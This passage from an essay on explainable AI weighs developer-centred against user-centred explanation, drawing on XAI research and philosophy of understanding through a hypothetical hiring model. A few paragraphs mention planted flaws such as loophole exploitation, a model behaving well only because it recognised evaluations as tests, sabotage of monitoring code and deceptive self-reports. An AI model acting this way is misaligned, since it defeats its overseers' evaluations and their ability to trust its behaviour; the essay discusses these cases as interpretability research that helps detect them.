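Biecek and Samek give more practical reasons for rejecting the belief that a user study is the ultimate validation of an XAI method and that every paper with a new method should include one. They say reviewers often expect tests on a wide range of users, which makes it hard to publish methods meant only for advanced developers. They cite two papers on such methods, both co-written by Samek, but one appeared in a journal. They give no figures on rejections, so it is hard to tell how much reviewers are slowing the field's progress.

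Biecek and Samek then argue that testing explanations on lay people is often irrelevant. If a developer uses a method only while building a model, end users have no reason to evaluate its explanations because they will never see them. Researchers may also test a method on the wrong people. For example, a method meant for expert radiologists who know the technology may look bad, or misleadingly good, when tested on inexperienced medical students. They propose judging a method by whether it brings a measurable benefit, which may be different for a lay user, a radiologist and a developer.

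The first argument seems right. If a developer uses a chart of unit activations to find the gap penalty, it doesn't matter whether April could have read the chart. But the radiologist example is an argument for better user studies that recruit the right participants.

Measuring a benefit to developers may also require an experiment on people. One way is to hide a fault in a model and see who can find it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes such an exercise in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). One team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar audit in which the teams used different techniques, so that researchers could compare how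 well the techniques worked.

The planted flaw gives such an audit a right answer, so nobody has to ask participants whether they found an explanation clear or satisfying. But the participants are still people who receive information about a model and try to use it, so the audit is a user study with expert users. Biecek and Samek have a good case against compulsory testing on lay people, but it is much weaker as a case against testing on people at all.

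### Must explanations increase users' trust?

Biecek and Samek's fifth fallacy is that explanations must be for users and must increase their trust in the model. They object that not every end user is willing and able to read explanations, and that even SHAP and LIME can be very difficult to understand without some technical knowledge. Miller could reply that this only shows that nobody designed SHAP for lay people.

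Some evidence supports that reply. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students used the logit lens, a technique that shows which words a language model is closest to producing at each layer of its computation. One student typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" to see whether gender stereotypes appeared along the way. Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Nine of the ten students who completed the exploration found signs of something interesting.

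But the student with the pilot prompt didn't know how to draw firm conclusions about the model's general behaviour, which is what a developer most needs to do. Others also struggled to design experiments that would generalise. Graduate students at a summer school are also more willing to spend an afternoon on a language model than most job applicants would be.

The case against trust as a goal is stronger. An explanation can increase trust in a model that doesn't deserve it, and Biecek and Samek acknowledge this risk in explanations for lay users. In their follow-up, *Model Science* (2025), they say users should trust a model when it is right and be cautious when it is uncertain or wrong. A developer looking for bugs wants to know exactly where that caution is needed.

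End users can also have reasons to doubt a model, so this doesn't show that developers should come first. Biecek and Samek themselves say that an explanation may help a citizen challenge a decision. The two cultures are especially hard to tell apart in their main example of RED XAI, "Why Should I Trust You?", which introduced LIME. The paper's title is about trust, and it is famous for a picture of a husky that a model got wrong because it relied on the snow in the background.

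### What developers can do with an explanation

Biecek and Samek begin their case for developers with what a developer can understand. She has the technical knowledge to follow a complex explanation and may have access to the model's parameters and training data, so an explanation for her can include details that April's would have to leave out.

The developer also needs more than test scores. Biecek and Samek's follow-up describes an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright tag that often appeared in horse photos. As long as the test photos carry the same tag, the classifier will do well on them, and the developer will see no sign of a problem. An explanation that highlights the tag shows her that the model may fail on photos without it.

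The best reason for putting developers first is that when a developer fixes a fault, everyone who depends on the model benefits. Biecek and Samek imply this when they contrast a citizen concerned with one decision and an engineer who wants the model to work for all groups in the data. If 600 applicants to the hiring system have gaps between jobs and one in twenty of them asks for an explanation, 30 people find out about the penalty. If the developer finds and removes the penalty before the company uses the system, all 600 benefit, including those who would never have asked.

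The argument assumes that the developer regards the penalty as a fault. If the company believes that people with gaps make worse employees, the model is doing what the company wants and the developer has nothing to debug. In that case, an applicant's complaint may be the first sign that the company should reconsider. A fix may also come too late for April, who has already lost the job. Even a model with no faults would reject most applicants, and they would still want to know why.

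RED XAI also covers learning from models that work well. Biecek and Samek mention researchers who used explanations to discover a structural class of antibiotics, and others who studied the chess knowledge inside AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. Scientists benefit directly from this work, and other people benefit later if the discoveries are useful.

### Who mechanistic interpretability is for

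Researchers in mechanistic interpretability mostly work on the RED side, though they tend to state their purpose without saying who their explanations are for. Amodei wants an "MRI for AI" that would reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, much as a doctor uses scans to follow a treatment. Amodei mentions explanations for decisions about people only briefly, for instance when he notes that the law requires mortgage assessments to be explainable.

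Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest that monitoring a model's internal representations could help detect sabotage or deception before deployment, when the model has no end users yet. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, explicitly distinguish explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and place mechanistic interpretability in the second category. Lincroft and colleagues observe that the field's existing tools are likewise designed for people familiar with a model's machinery, and that the supporting code libraries require even more expertise.

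Barez and colleagues surveyed the field in November 2026 and list its aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling models' behaviour, along with scientific curiosity and discovery. They recommend six approaches for different needs, such as quick safety interventions, research on how capabilities develop, and training language models for release. The only one they recommend for general users is "introspective interpretability", in which people ask the model to explain itself. But they rate it low on robustness to deception, and say such self-reports are weak evidence that needs independent checking. A general user who only asks the model can't do that checking.

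Nanda describes his aim as research that yields "true and useful insights for making AGI go well", where AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across most tasks. He judges progress by objective tasks that stand in for that aim. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's evaluations, but only because it had recognised that they were tests. Researchers compared its internal activity on two kinds of prompt:

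test direction = activity on "you're in a test" − activity on "you are talking to a real user"

They subtracted this direction from the model's activity. The model then no longer seemed to treat the evaluations as tests, so they could resume looking for misalignment.

This was a success by Biecek and Samek's standard of measurable benefit, but Barez and colleagues point out that it did not fully explain how the model recognises a test. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, including just prompting the model, and to add complexity only when those fail. Some of the most useful tools explain very little, and someone who wants a safe model may be happy with them. Usefulness to developers therefore can't be the whole test of a good explanation.

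Understanding a model's mechanisms may not make it safer. Barez and colleagues say many researchers assume that it does, and that this assumption remains largely untested.

### Developers are people too

Miller's concern still applies when explanations serve developers first, because developers can misunderstand explanations too. Biecek and Samek's follow-up cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists often misread the output of interpretability tools and became overconfident in their models. Developers also differ in what they need. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* notes that a senior developer may understand low-level metrics while a new team member needs a higher-level view.

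Developers also have to explain a model's behavior to each other. Nanda imagines catching a model that has put a serious security vulnerability into important monitoring code. The model may have done it deliberately or may just have been confused, and he expects a proper response only if someone can make a rigorous case for what happened, why, and whether it matters. The researcher who understands the model then has to persuade people who don't, which is the kind of social process Miller describes.

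Biecek and Samek accept much of this in their follow-up. They make "interface" one of the four pillars of studying models, along with verification, explanation and control. They cite Miller, treat users' trust and understanding as central measures of an interface's success, and describe user studies as a way to improve interfaces. This is a considerable concession, since a year earlier they had complained about reviewers who ask for such studies. The two papers are compatible if user studies test the interface and other methods test whether the explanation behind it is faithful.

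Developers can test their interpretation of an explanation, even if they understand explanations no better than other people do. If a developer thinks a chart shows a penalty for gaps between jobs, she can add a gap to some test applications and see whether their scores fall. April can't rerun the model, so she can't check her interpretation this way. This is a good reason to give developers explanations that would be risky to give to April, though the overconfidence that Kaur and colleagues found suggests that developers don't always check.

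### Are two groups enough?

Another problem with the BLUE category is that it groups April with the hiring manager. Biecek and Samek's own example is a model that estimates people's risk of dying from Covid-19, which a health service could use to decide who gets vaccinated first. They say the BLUE user could be a patient or a doctor, and that transparency matters for winning users' trust. But a doctor needs to know when to overrule the model, and a patient far down the list may want grounds to contest her place. If the model is wrong, an explanation that increases their trust in it could make both less likely to challenge it.

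The radiologist is hard to place too. She is an expert but not a developer, and when Biecek and Samek discuss user studies, they list her separately from the lay user and the developer. They suggest the name "Purple XAI" for methods that both developers and end users can use, and include SHAP methods in this group, although they warn elsewhere that lay people may find SHAP very hard to understand.

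Biecek and Samek know that many applications will fit neither group. They stop at two because longer lists of stakeholders, though more complete, are harder to remember and apply. This is a fair reason if the aim is to draw researchers' attention to neglected work, as Breiman did, but a poor one if the colours are to decide which test an explanation must pass. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) adopts the colours for governing AI in institutions, and assigns compliance officers and institutional auditors to RED but regulators to BLUE. An auditor and a regulator may examine the same hiring system for the same bias, yet the auditor would get technical detail and the regulator an explanation meant for the general public.

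## The view that the audience and purpose set the standard

An auditor checking the hiring system for bias may want to see how the model scored individual applications, while a regulator may want only totals for each group of applicants. Many researchers conclude from cases like this that judging an explanation requires knowing who will receive it and what it is for, and that neither end users nor developers come first.

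Few people oppose the view when it is stated this generally. Miller quotes Hanson on the different explanations of one road death, and Biecek and Samek give their two audiences different criteria. People disagree about what each audience needs, and about who should go without if a company can't serve them all.

### Six roles and four questions

Tomsett and colleagues divide the people involved with an AI system into six roles. Creators own or build the system, operators enter data and receive the output, and executors make decisions based on it. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose personal data helped train the model, and examiners audit or investigate the system.

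People in the less obvious roles have different needs. Someone whose application from three years ago is now in the training data has no ranking to ask about, but she may want to know what the company does with her data and whether deleting it would change anything. Deleting it would not change a neural network until the company retrained the model. An examiner reviewing an old decision needs the explanation the system would have given at the time, which can be hard to provide if the model has changed since.

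Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, asks what people in each role need to know. He starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea that a system is opaque to a particular person, at a particular time, if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the things she could cite to explain what the system does. For most people, the model's weights are the wrong kind of thing. To find the right kind, he borrows four questions from David Marr's work in cognitive science:

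- *What* does the system do, meaning which outputs does it give for which inputs?
- *Why* does it do that, meaning which features of the world is it responding to?
- *How* does it get from input to output?
- *Where* in the hardware does this happen?

The table applies his scheme to the hiring system, with invented answers.

| Role | Person | Question | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Assistant who enters applications | What? | Enter gaps in months; the output is a rank |
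| Executor | Hiring manager | Why? | The ranking mostly follows test results and employment record |
| Decision-subject | April | Why? | Her gap between jobs lowered her rank |
| Data-subject | Past applicant | Why? | The training data include her age and test results |
| Examiner | Auditor | Why? | Applicants born abroad rank lower because of their birthplace |
| Creator | Developer | How? Where? | These units respond to gaps and lower the score |

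Zednik's "why" is about the world outside the system. He illustrates it with a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones by the weather in the photographs, much as the horse classifier used a copyright tag. A commander who saw an image highlighting the clouds would know not to rely on the network, and would not need to know anything about its units.

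The scheme is less tidy than the table suggests. Zednik gives examiners why-questions in the body of his paper, but in the conclusion he groups them with creators, who ask how. He also limits April to why-questions for two reasons. The answers are what she needs, and her data belong to her while the processes that handle them belong to the company. The second reason is about what she is entitled to know, and she might need to know more than that to challenge her rejection.

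### Why a role is not enough

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that classifying people by role confuses what they know with what they need. Developers usually know the most about machine learning and need detailed debugging tools, but an auditor might want the same detail without having the same expertise. The paper instead describes a person's knowledge and objectives separately. Someone in any role might want to check a model for bias, for example.

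*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper on the construction industry, summarises a scheme by Langer and colleagues (2021) that starts from what people want of a system. The scheme groups people by whether they operate a system, try to improve it, are subject to its decisions, deploy it or regulate it. Each group has desiderata, or things it wants from the system, and each desideratum has two facets. The substantial facet is whether the system has the desired property, and the epistemic facet is whether the person can tell. If the developer removes the penalty for gaps, April gets the fairer ranking she wanted, but she can't know that until somebody shows her. A reassuring but false explanation satisfies neither facet, even if it convinces her that the ranking is fairer.

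In companies, people also work out their needs together. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) studied industry practice in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* and found that builders, "breakers" and consumers of models negotiated what interpretability meant at each stage of a project. Unlike April, the hiring manager could take part in such discussions.

### Explanation as a means to an end

Philosophers have turned the point about audiences into a general account of explanation. Writing about medical AI in *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) argue that explainability depends on context, audience and purpose, and so reject the idea that it is a single property researchers can measure and optimise. They also warn that without an overall definition, researchers from different disciplines may misunderstand each other. For example, one team may call a diagnostic system explainable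 because its engineers can trace errors, while another may deny it because patients can't follow the result. Explanatory pragmatism is meant to give both teams a common framework in which they would have to specify who the system is explainable to and for what purpose.

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, starts from a principle about rational choice. If someone has an epistemic end, meaning something she wants to know or believe correctly, she ought to adopt certain means if and only if they further that end. He then describes XAI as the search for

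instruments that produce explanations of topic *t* for stakeholder *s* to achieve goal *g*.

An instrument, meaning a method such as LIME, can be judged only once the topic, stakeholder and goal are specified. An applicant with an interest in machine learning might ask why a bank rejected her and also how its system works inside. She needs two explanations because the topics differ, even though the stakeholder is the same. Buchholz thinks Zednik's account misses this because it derives people's needs from their roles.

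The goal matters as well. Suppose April learns that she would have come fourth with two more years of experience. If the system overlooked two years of her career, this helps her contest the decision. It is less useful for deciding what to do next, because two more years in her job would also change her age and perhaps her salary, and the model may respond to those too. Buchholz draws on the criticism that counterfactual explanations ignore how one change in the world causes others, and concludes that they suit contesting a decision but not planning for a better one.

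His account assumes that some method can answer the question. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, doubt that this is often true. They list seven questions that an imagined user might ask about her spam filter, such as why it caught a certain email, how it works and what distinguishes spam from normal mail. They conclude that current XAI algorithms can answer only questions that amount to asking how to represent the model as a simple function of attributes people can interpret. If April asks whether she would have been bad at the job, no choice of method will help.

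Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, describes a more mathematical version of the means-end view, which she developed with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun. They ask researchers to specify a decision, the information available, the uncertain fact on which success depends and a rule for scoring the result. Suppose the hiring manager gets one point for each good employee she interviews and each bad one she turns down, and half the applicants would be good. Someone who made the same decision every time would average 0.5. If a perfectly rational person with full access to the applications would average 0.8, the most anyone can gain from information about individual applicants is

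0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

If that person could reach 0.7 from the manager's own judgements alone, the applications would add only 0.1. If explanations raised the manager's average by 0.05 in an experiment, that result would then look much better than it does at first.

A perfectly rational person would gain nothing from an explanation like "test results +4, employment record −8", because it contains no information about the outcome that isn't already in the application. Such explanations can only help people who don't make full use of the information they have. That includes everyone, but it means that the value of an explanation depends on the weaknesses of the person who gets it.

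### Can people reach the goal without an explanation?

If explanations are only a means, something else may work better. Krishnan argues for this in *Against Interpretability* (2020), which Buchholz discusses. One can set out the argument like this:

1. People want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as safety or non-discrimination.
2. "Interpretability" and "explainability" have no precise definition, and talking about them hides those goals.
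3. People can often reach the goals in other ways.
4. Researchers should therefore start from the goals and consider every method of reaching them, whether or not it makes a model interpretable.

The first premise is true of most requests for an explanation but not all. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) includes understanding for its own sake among the purposes of understanding, as when someone studies an AI-generated proof out of curiosity. April may also feel that the company owes her a reason even if she can do nothing with it.

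Renftle and colleagues support the next two premises. They find that XAI researchers commonly point out that a model lacks explainability, offer a method that supplies it, and expect trust to result. But an explanation may be neither sufficient nor necessary for trust. It may not convince anyone, and people may also trust a model because of its past performance or the reputation of those who recommend it.

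Non-discrimination seems to fit the argument too. The company can run the developer's test of adding a gap to some applications, and retrain the model if their ranks fall, without anyone knowing how the model works. However, a pair of applications that differ in one respect and get different ranks is very close to a counterfactual explanation. Whether the company has managed without interpretability therefore depends on what "interpretability" means, which is Krishnan's complaint.

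The third premise is weaker when nobody knows what to test for. The company will only try adding gaps if someone suspects that gaps matter. The premise also fails when a person wants the reason itself. If April wants to dispute the grounds for her rejection, she has to know them. Krishnan's conclusion still holds, because it is only that researchers should consider the alternatives, but it gives no reason to expect that the alternatives will usually be better.

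### Which qualities people want

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked people which qualities of an explanation matter for which tasks. They surveyed 35 XAI experts, most of them researchers, and assigned each one of five applications, including hiring. The experts rated 12 qualities on a five-point scale from "not important" to "very important" for up to six tasks. Some of their average ratings were:

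| Quality | Improving the model | Auditing the model | Assessing its capabilities | Making a decision with its help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.54 | 4.09 | 4.14 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.94 | 3.49 | 4.20 | 3.97 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 4.37 | 3.23 | 3.11 |
| Interactivity | 3.33 | 3.89 | 3.80 | 4.29 |

Completeness means that the explanation covers everything the system uses, or helps people understand many of its outputs. The experts considered completeness much more important for an auditor than for someone making a single decision. The relative importance of the qualities varied significantly with the task (p = 0.038) but not with the application. But the survey had only about seven experts per application, so it could easily have missed a difference between hiring and medicine.

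Liao and colleagues then surveyed 32 crowd workers with investment experience about an AI investment adviser. Their priorities shifted between tasks much as the experts' did, but they rated some qualities differently. For adjusting the system to their own needs, they gave personalisation 4.09, while the experts gave it 2.94. For making decisions, the experts rated interactivity highest, while the crowd workers put it seventh, at 3.81. Researchers may therefore value dialogue more than users do. But Mindlin and colleagues found that people who could ask questions understood a model better without feeling that they did, so the crowd workers may have underrated interactivity.

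The survey gives limited support to the view that purpose matters. The experts' average rating for faithfulness never fell below 4.09, so they didn't think only developers need it. The participants also gave opinions about imagined situations without using any explanations. And nobody rated explanations for a person in April's position, because Liao and colleagues left out the task of contesting a decision and the investors imagined a system they would use themselves.

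### Judging research by what people do with it

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) apply the means-end idea to research on how neural networks work. They call research actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people would not have made without the insight.

Actionability depends on how precisely the researchers specify an action (concreteness) and how well they show that it helps (validation). If a researcher finds units in the hiring model that respond to gaps between jobs, and writes only that this "could make hiring fairer", her work is low on both. It becomes concrete if she specifies which units to switch off, and validated if she also shows that switching them off removes the penalty for gaps without making the rankings worse. Work that is low on both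 can still be valuable. Orgad and colleagues mention an early account of parts of a language model as a kind of memory, which proposed no particular action but inspired later methods for editing what models have learned.

They also list who might act:

| Audience | Possible action | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; ways to modify behaviour |
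| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Domain experts and practitioners | Check the model's reasoning; improve their own work process | Explanations in terms of their field |
| End users | Trust or override an output; change their own behaviour | A general rationale in plain terms; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules on compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

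An auditor who wants to examine single applications would not get what she needs from the last row, and April can't override her ranking.

Orgad and colleagues answer three objections. David Bau defends curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody can yet tell which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree, and say they want actionability to be a standard for evaluating research, not a requirement for every paper. Others think that safety should be the only goal, and that using interpretability to improve performance could be harmful. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader goal centred on human users that includes both, but they say little about why the worry is mistaken. The last objection is that interpretability may not be able to produce useful results. They concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that interpretability beats simpler methods, and they cite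 a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning were often better at steering language models. They reply that some work has already succeeded and that the field is young. They want researchers to compare their methods with these alternatives as well as with each other, which is also the fairest way to test Krishnan's third premise.

A harder problem is that the definition doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones. If an employer learned from an explanation how to word rejections to reduce complaints, and complaints then fell, the work would be concrete and validated. Orgad and colleagues say actions should ideally lead to improvements such as better safety, but the definition doesn't require this.

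They also separate their proposal from "actionable explainability", which helps people act on a model's outputs, for instance by telling an applicant what to change to get a loan. This matches some 2026 work that uses "interpretability" for research on how models work and "explainability" for justifying their outputs to users. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, likewise review the two under separate headings. Other researchers use the words differently. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) defines explainability as the degree to which a human can understand the reasons for a system's decisions, and that human could be a developer as well as April. Tomsett and colleagues treat interpretability as what a person gains from an explanation and can use, so a system might be interpretable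 to the developer but not to April, or the reverse.

### When audiences compete

Two audiences sometimes need different explanations. The hiring system might explain April's rank by showing the past applicants most like her and how they fared. The developer could use this to find misleading examples in the training data. The company can't show it to April, because it would reveal other people's personal details. Tomsett and colleagues suggest withholding such explanations from some roles for this reason. The company can give April a different explanation instead. Zhu and colleagues recommend preparing separate accounts for separate audiences from the same evidence. They add that the truth doesn't depend on who is asking, so a simplified account must keep the relationships that matter for its purpose.

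Writing a second explanation doesn't help when interests conflict. Like the lender who worries that applicants will game its system, the company may not want April to know exactly how much each part of her record counted against her, and a better explanation for the manager wouldn't change that. The company can use Buchholz's principle to work out which explanation serves April's goal and which serves its own, but not which goal should prevail. Tomsett and colleagues observe that a system's owners will ultimately decide who gets which explanations. They are probably right, but making this a rule would let the company settle every conflict with April in its own favour.

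Limited money raises the same problem. Suppose the company can afford only one of three things: a debugging tool for the developer, a better display for the manager, or individual explanations for rejected applicants. Zhu and colleagues say that a system need not serve everyone, but that designers should state whom they intend to serve and which trade-offs they accept. Ziems and colleagues say there is no formula for choosing among the people a system affects indirectly. They suggest considering who has little say in the design, who is most likely to be harmed, and who might benefit in unintended ways.

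April does well on the first two of these counts, but that doesn't mean the company should spend the money on explanations for applicants. She and others like her may gain more if the developer finds and removes the gap penalty. Lists of roles make this easy to miss because they match each person with her own explanation, although people can also benefit from explanations that someone else reads. To choose between the explanations and the debugging tool, the company needs a further principle, such as preventing the most harm or giving people the reasons they are owed. These principles can favour different audiences.

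## What philosophers of science mean by understanding

The company will need to know whether its explanation worked, whoever it decides to serve. Most XAI researchers would say that an explanation worked if the person who received it now understands, but they often don't say what understanding means. Those who do say have mostly borrowed their definitions from philosophers of science, who disagree about whether understanding is anything more than having a good explanation.

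### Understanding as a by-product

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions at the time. Suppose a water pipe bursts on a cold night. Water expands when it freezes, the water in the pipe froze, and the pipe was too rigid to stretch, so it burst. Whether this deduction is sound doesn't depend on whether anybody can follow it. Hempel wrote in 1965 that words like "comprehensible" "do not belong to the vocabulary of logic", because they refer to psychological or pragmatic aspects of explanation (quoted in de Jong and De Haro, *Technological Understanding*, 2025).

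Wesley Salmon argued instead that an explanation shows how an event fits into the causal structure of the world. But Páez groups him with Hempel, because both regarded understanding as a psychological by-product. They thought that once philosophers had a proper account of explanation, any remaining questions about understanding could be left to psychologists.

If Hempel and Salmon were right, XAI researchers could judge an explanation without considering the explainee. For the hiring system, a printout of all the applications and every weight in the model would then be a good explanation. The weights aren't laws of nature, but the printout has roughly the form Hempel wanted, since anyone with enough patience could deduce from it that April comes tenth. The developer could have made this deduction from the start, and she still can't say why April came tenth. XAI exists largely because people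 in her position want more than such a deduction.

Hempel had good reason to be wary, because people's sense of having understood is unreliable, as Mindlin and colleagues found with their income predictions. Speith and colleagues cite an earlier study by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who tested people's understanding of everyday objects by having them explain the objects with diagrams, and found that they had consistently overrated what they understood. If understanding were only a feeling, philosophers and XAI researchers would do well to ignore it.

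### Seeing what follows without calculating

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks argued in 2005 that understanding is a skill. In *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?* (2018), De Haro and de Regt describe a student who says that the earth is warming "because of the greenhouse effect." He knows the cause, but they argue that he understands the warming only if he can apply what he knows and see what follows in particular cases. Peter Lipton, by contrast, thought that understanding was just more knowledge, specifically of causes.

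In *The epistemic value of understanding*, De Regt (2009) argues against Hempel that science can't reach its own aims without the skill of working with theories, because theories don't produce explanations by themselves. De Haro and de Regt give the example of quantum mechanics, which does not simply supply true statements about real hydrogen atoms. A physicist has to build a model of the atom, deciding what to idealise and where to approximate. She learns to make these decisions through training and practice, and no set of strict rules could replace her judgement.

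De Regt and Dieks therefore require theories to be intelligible. They count a theory as intelligible to scientists in a given context if those scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms "without performing exact calculations". A second criterion covers the understanding of phenomena. As Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) summarise the original version in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, scientists can understand a phenomenon if an intelligible theory of it exists. De Regt revised this criterion heavily in 2017, so that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is internally consistent.

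De Regt and Dieks illustrate intelligibility with the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a huge number of moving molecules. The molecules exert pressure by hitting the walls of their container. If someone heats the gas without letting it expand, the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls more often and harder, and the pressure rises. If someone squeezes the gas into a smaller space at the same temperature, the molecules hit the walls more often, and the pressure rises again. A person who can reason like this finds the theory intelligible. The exact relationship, from the textbook chapter *Chapter 13 Temperature, Kinetic Theory, and the Gas Laws*, is

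P × V = ⅓ × N × m × v²

where P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, m the mass of each and v² the average of their squared speeds. If every molecule doubles its speed, the pressure goes up four times. A student can get that answer by putting numbers into the formula. Someone who understands the theory can also see where the four comes from, since there are twice as many collisions and each is twice as hard.

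Intelligibility depends on the scientist as well as the theory. Many physicists find a theory easier to use if they can picture what it describes, and Erwin Schrödinger complained that Werner Heisenberg's abstract version of quantum mechanics could not be pictured. De Regt thinks pictures are useful but not required, because scientists with other skills can manage without them. He denies that this makes intelligibility a matter of taste. One can test whether a given group of physicists can foresee a theory's consequences, even though different groups will get different results.

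De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, say that passing the test is enough to show that a theory is intelligible, but is not the only way. They also say that the test mainly suits the physical sciences, where theories are quantitative. Mieke Boon has argued for a broader definition, in which a theory is intelligible to people if they can reason with it to solve relevant problems.

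Krenn and colleagues chose de Regt and Dieks's theory for their work on AI in science because they could use it to check from results whether scientists had understood something. They imagined an AI system discovering the best material yet for storing energy. The discovery might transform batteries, but it would not count as understanding unless chemists could use the principles behind it elsewhere without computing everything again. They likewise called AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, an oracle that did not directly provide understanding.

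### Tying understanding to correct explanation

Michael Strevens holds that a person understands a phenomenon scientifically only by grasping a correct explanation of it. Kareem Khalifa goes further and claims that philosophers can restate every important idea about scientific understanding, without loss, as ideas about explanations and how people know them. On both views, scientific understanding requires a good explanation.

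Some objections to de Regt show why they insist on this. The reviewer of his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that a just-so story could apparently be intelligible, be consistent and fit the observations. Suppose the company tells April that the system "prefers people who show commitment". She can easily see what follows from that, and it may fit every ranking she hears about, but the model could be doing something else. De Regt could answer that more rankings would probably show that the story is wrong, but April won't see them, so this answer is more useful to the developer than to her.

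Lipton objected that people can understand without an explanation. Páez repeats Lipton's example of an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Someone who watches one may see why a planet sometimes appears to move backwards in the sky without being able to put it into words. People also learn how a machine works by moving a lever and watching what happens. A developer who has spent months changing applications and rerunning the ranking may have a similar feel for her model. Strevens would say she understands the model only if she grasps an explanation, whereas Lipton would count the feel as understanding. If Lipton is right, XAI researchers should give people things to experiment with as well as statements to read.

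Strevens's and Khalifa's accounts don't favor either side of the XAI dispute. If understanding requires a correct explanation, a pleasant conversation that leaves April with a false account has failed. But she also has to grasp the explanation, so a correct one that she can't follow has failed too. Philosophers also dispute how strict the demand for truth should be when nobody can describe the model completely.

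### Understanding why, understanding the whole and knowing what it is for

Philosophers also distinguish between things a person might understand. Understanding-why means grasping why a particular fact or output came about, such as why April was ranked tenth. Alison Hills describes it through abilities which, according to Speith and colleagues, include following an explanation, giving it in one's own words, and drawing conclusions about relevantly similar cases. If April hears that a two-year gap between jobs lowered her rank, she might follow that and repeat it accurately to a friend. Saying what the system would probably do with the friend's application, which has a three-month gap, is a harder test of her understanding.

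Objectual understanding is grasping how the parts of a whole subject or system relate to one another. Stephen Grimm describes its object as a system whose parts depend on one another in various ways. Someone with objectual understanding of the ranking model would know how gaps, test results and experience combine, and when one of them stops affecting the ranking.

Grimm thinks that understanding-why is objectual understanding on a small scale, and Páez agrees. He considers a man who has often heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming. The man can't say what would happen if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano as large as Krakatoa erupted, because he knows nothing about how the atmosphere works. April is in the same position if all she knows is that two more years of experience would have put her fourth. She can't tell what one more year would have done, or whether a better test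 result would have had the same effect. In Páez's view, she can't fully understand her rejection without understanding something about the model.

A person with functional understanding knows what a system is for and what it does, without knowing how it does it. For example, they can explain that an alarm clock beeps because its owner wants to get up at seven, without knowing that a circuit has closed. Páez draws on work by Tania Lombrozo and Daniel Wilkenfeld, who argue that people can have this kind of understanding while ignoring the mechanism, and that they often prefer it and seem to find it easier.

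Páez thinks XAI researchers who settle for functional understanding have partly given up on explaining why a model does what it does. He puts LIME and saliency maps in this category because they relate inputs to outputs without describing how the model works inside. His main worry is that new data may differ from the data the model learned from. Suppose the hiring model learned from years when few good employees had gaps between jobs, and then a recession puts thousands of good people out of work. Someone who knows only that the model has been accurate will have no warning that it may now misjudge applicants. He also thinks a model's past accuracy alone couldn't settle who is to blame for a harmful decision. But he accepts that functional understanding is enough when little is at stake, as with film recommendations.

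Páez is too critical of explanations that only relate an input to an output. The one that highlighted the copyright tag on the horse photographs would give a developer just such a warning. Páez also says that people who change inputs and watch the outputs can form only generalisations with "a very weak inductive base". That is true of April if she tries three versions of her application, but not of a developer who adds a gap to ten thousand applications.

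### Páez's pragmatic turn

Páez argues that XAI researchers should begin by saying what it means for a stakeholder to understand a model or a decision. They explain models to make them understandable to stakeholders, so he thinks their methods lack a well-defined goal until they can say this. He calls his proposal pragmatic because what counts as success depends on the stakeholder's background knowledge and interests.

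Páez's best argument for this compares the users of AI with students of science. A physics student starts with simplified explanations and gradually acquires the knowledge and skill to master the best ones. Nobody expects the same of a doctor who consults a diagnostic model or a parole officer who reads a risk score, because they have their own professions and aren't supposed to become computer scientists. If an explanation is too hard for them, we can't expect them to grow into it. Páez concludes that researchers who build explanations for themselves are making the mistake that Miller, Howe and Sonenberg described, and he endorses their remedy of drawing on psychology and philosophy.

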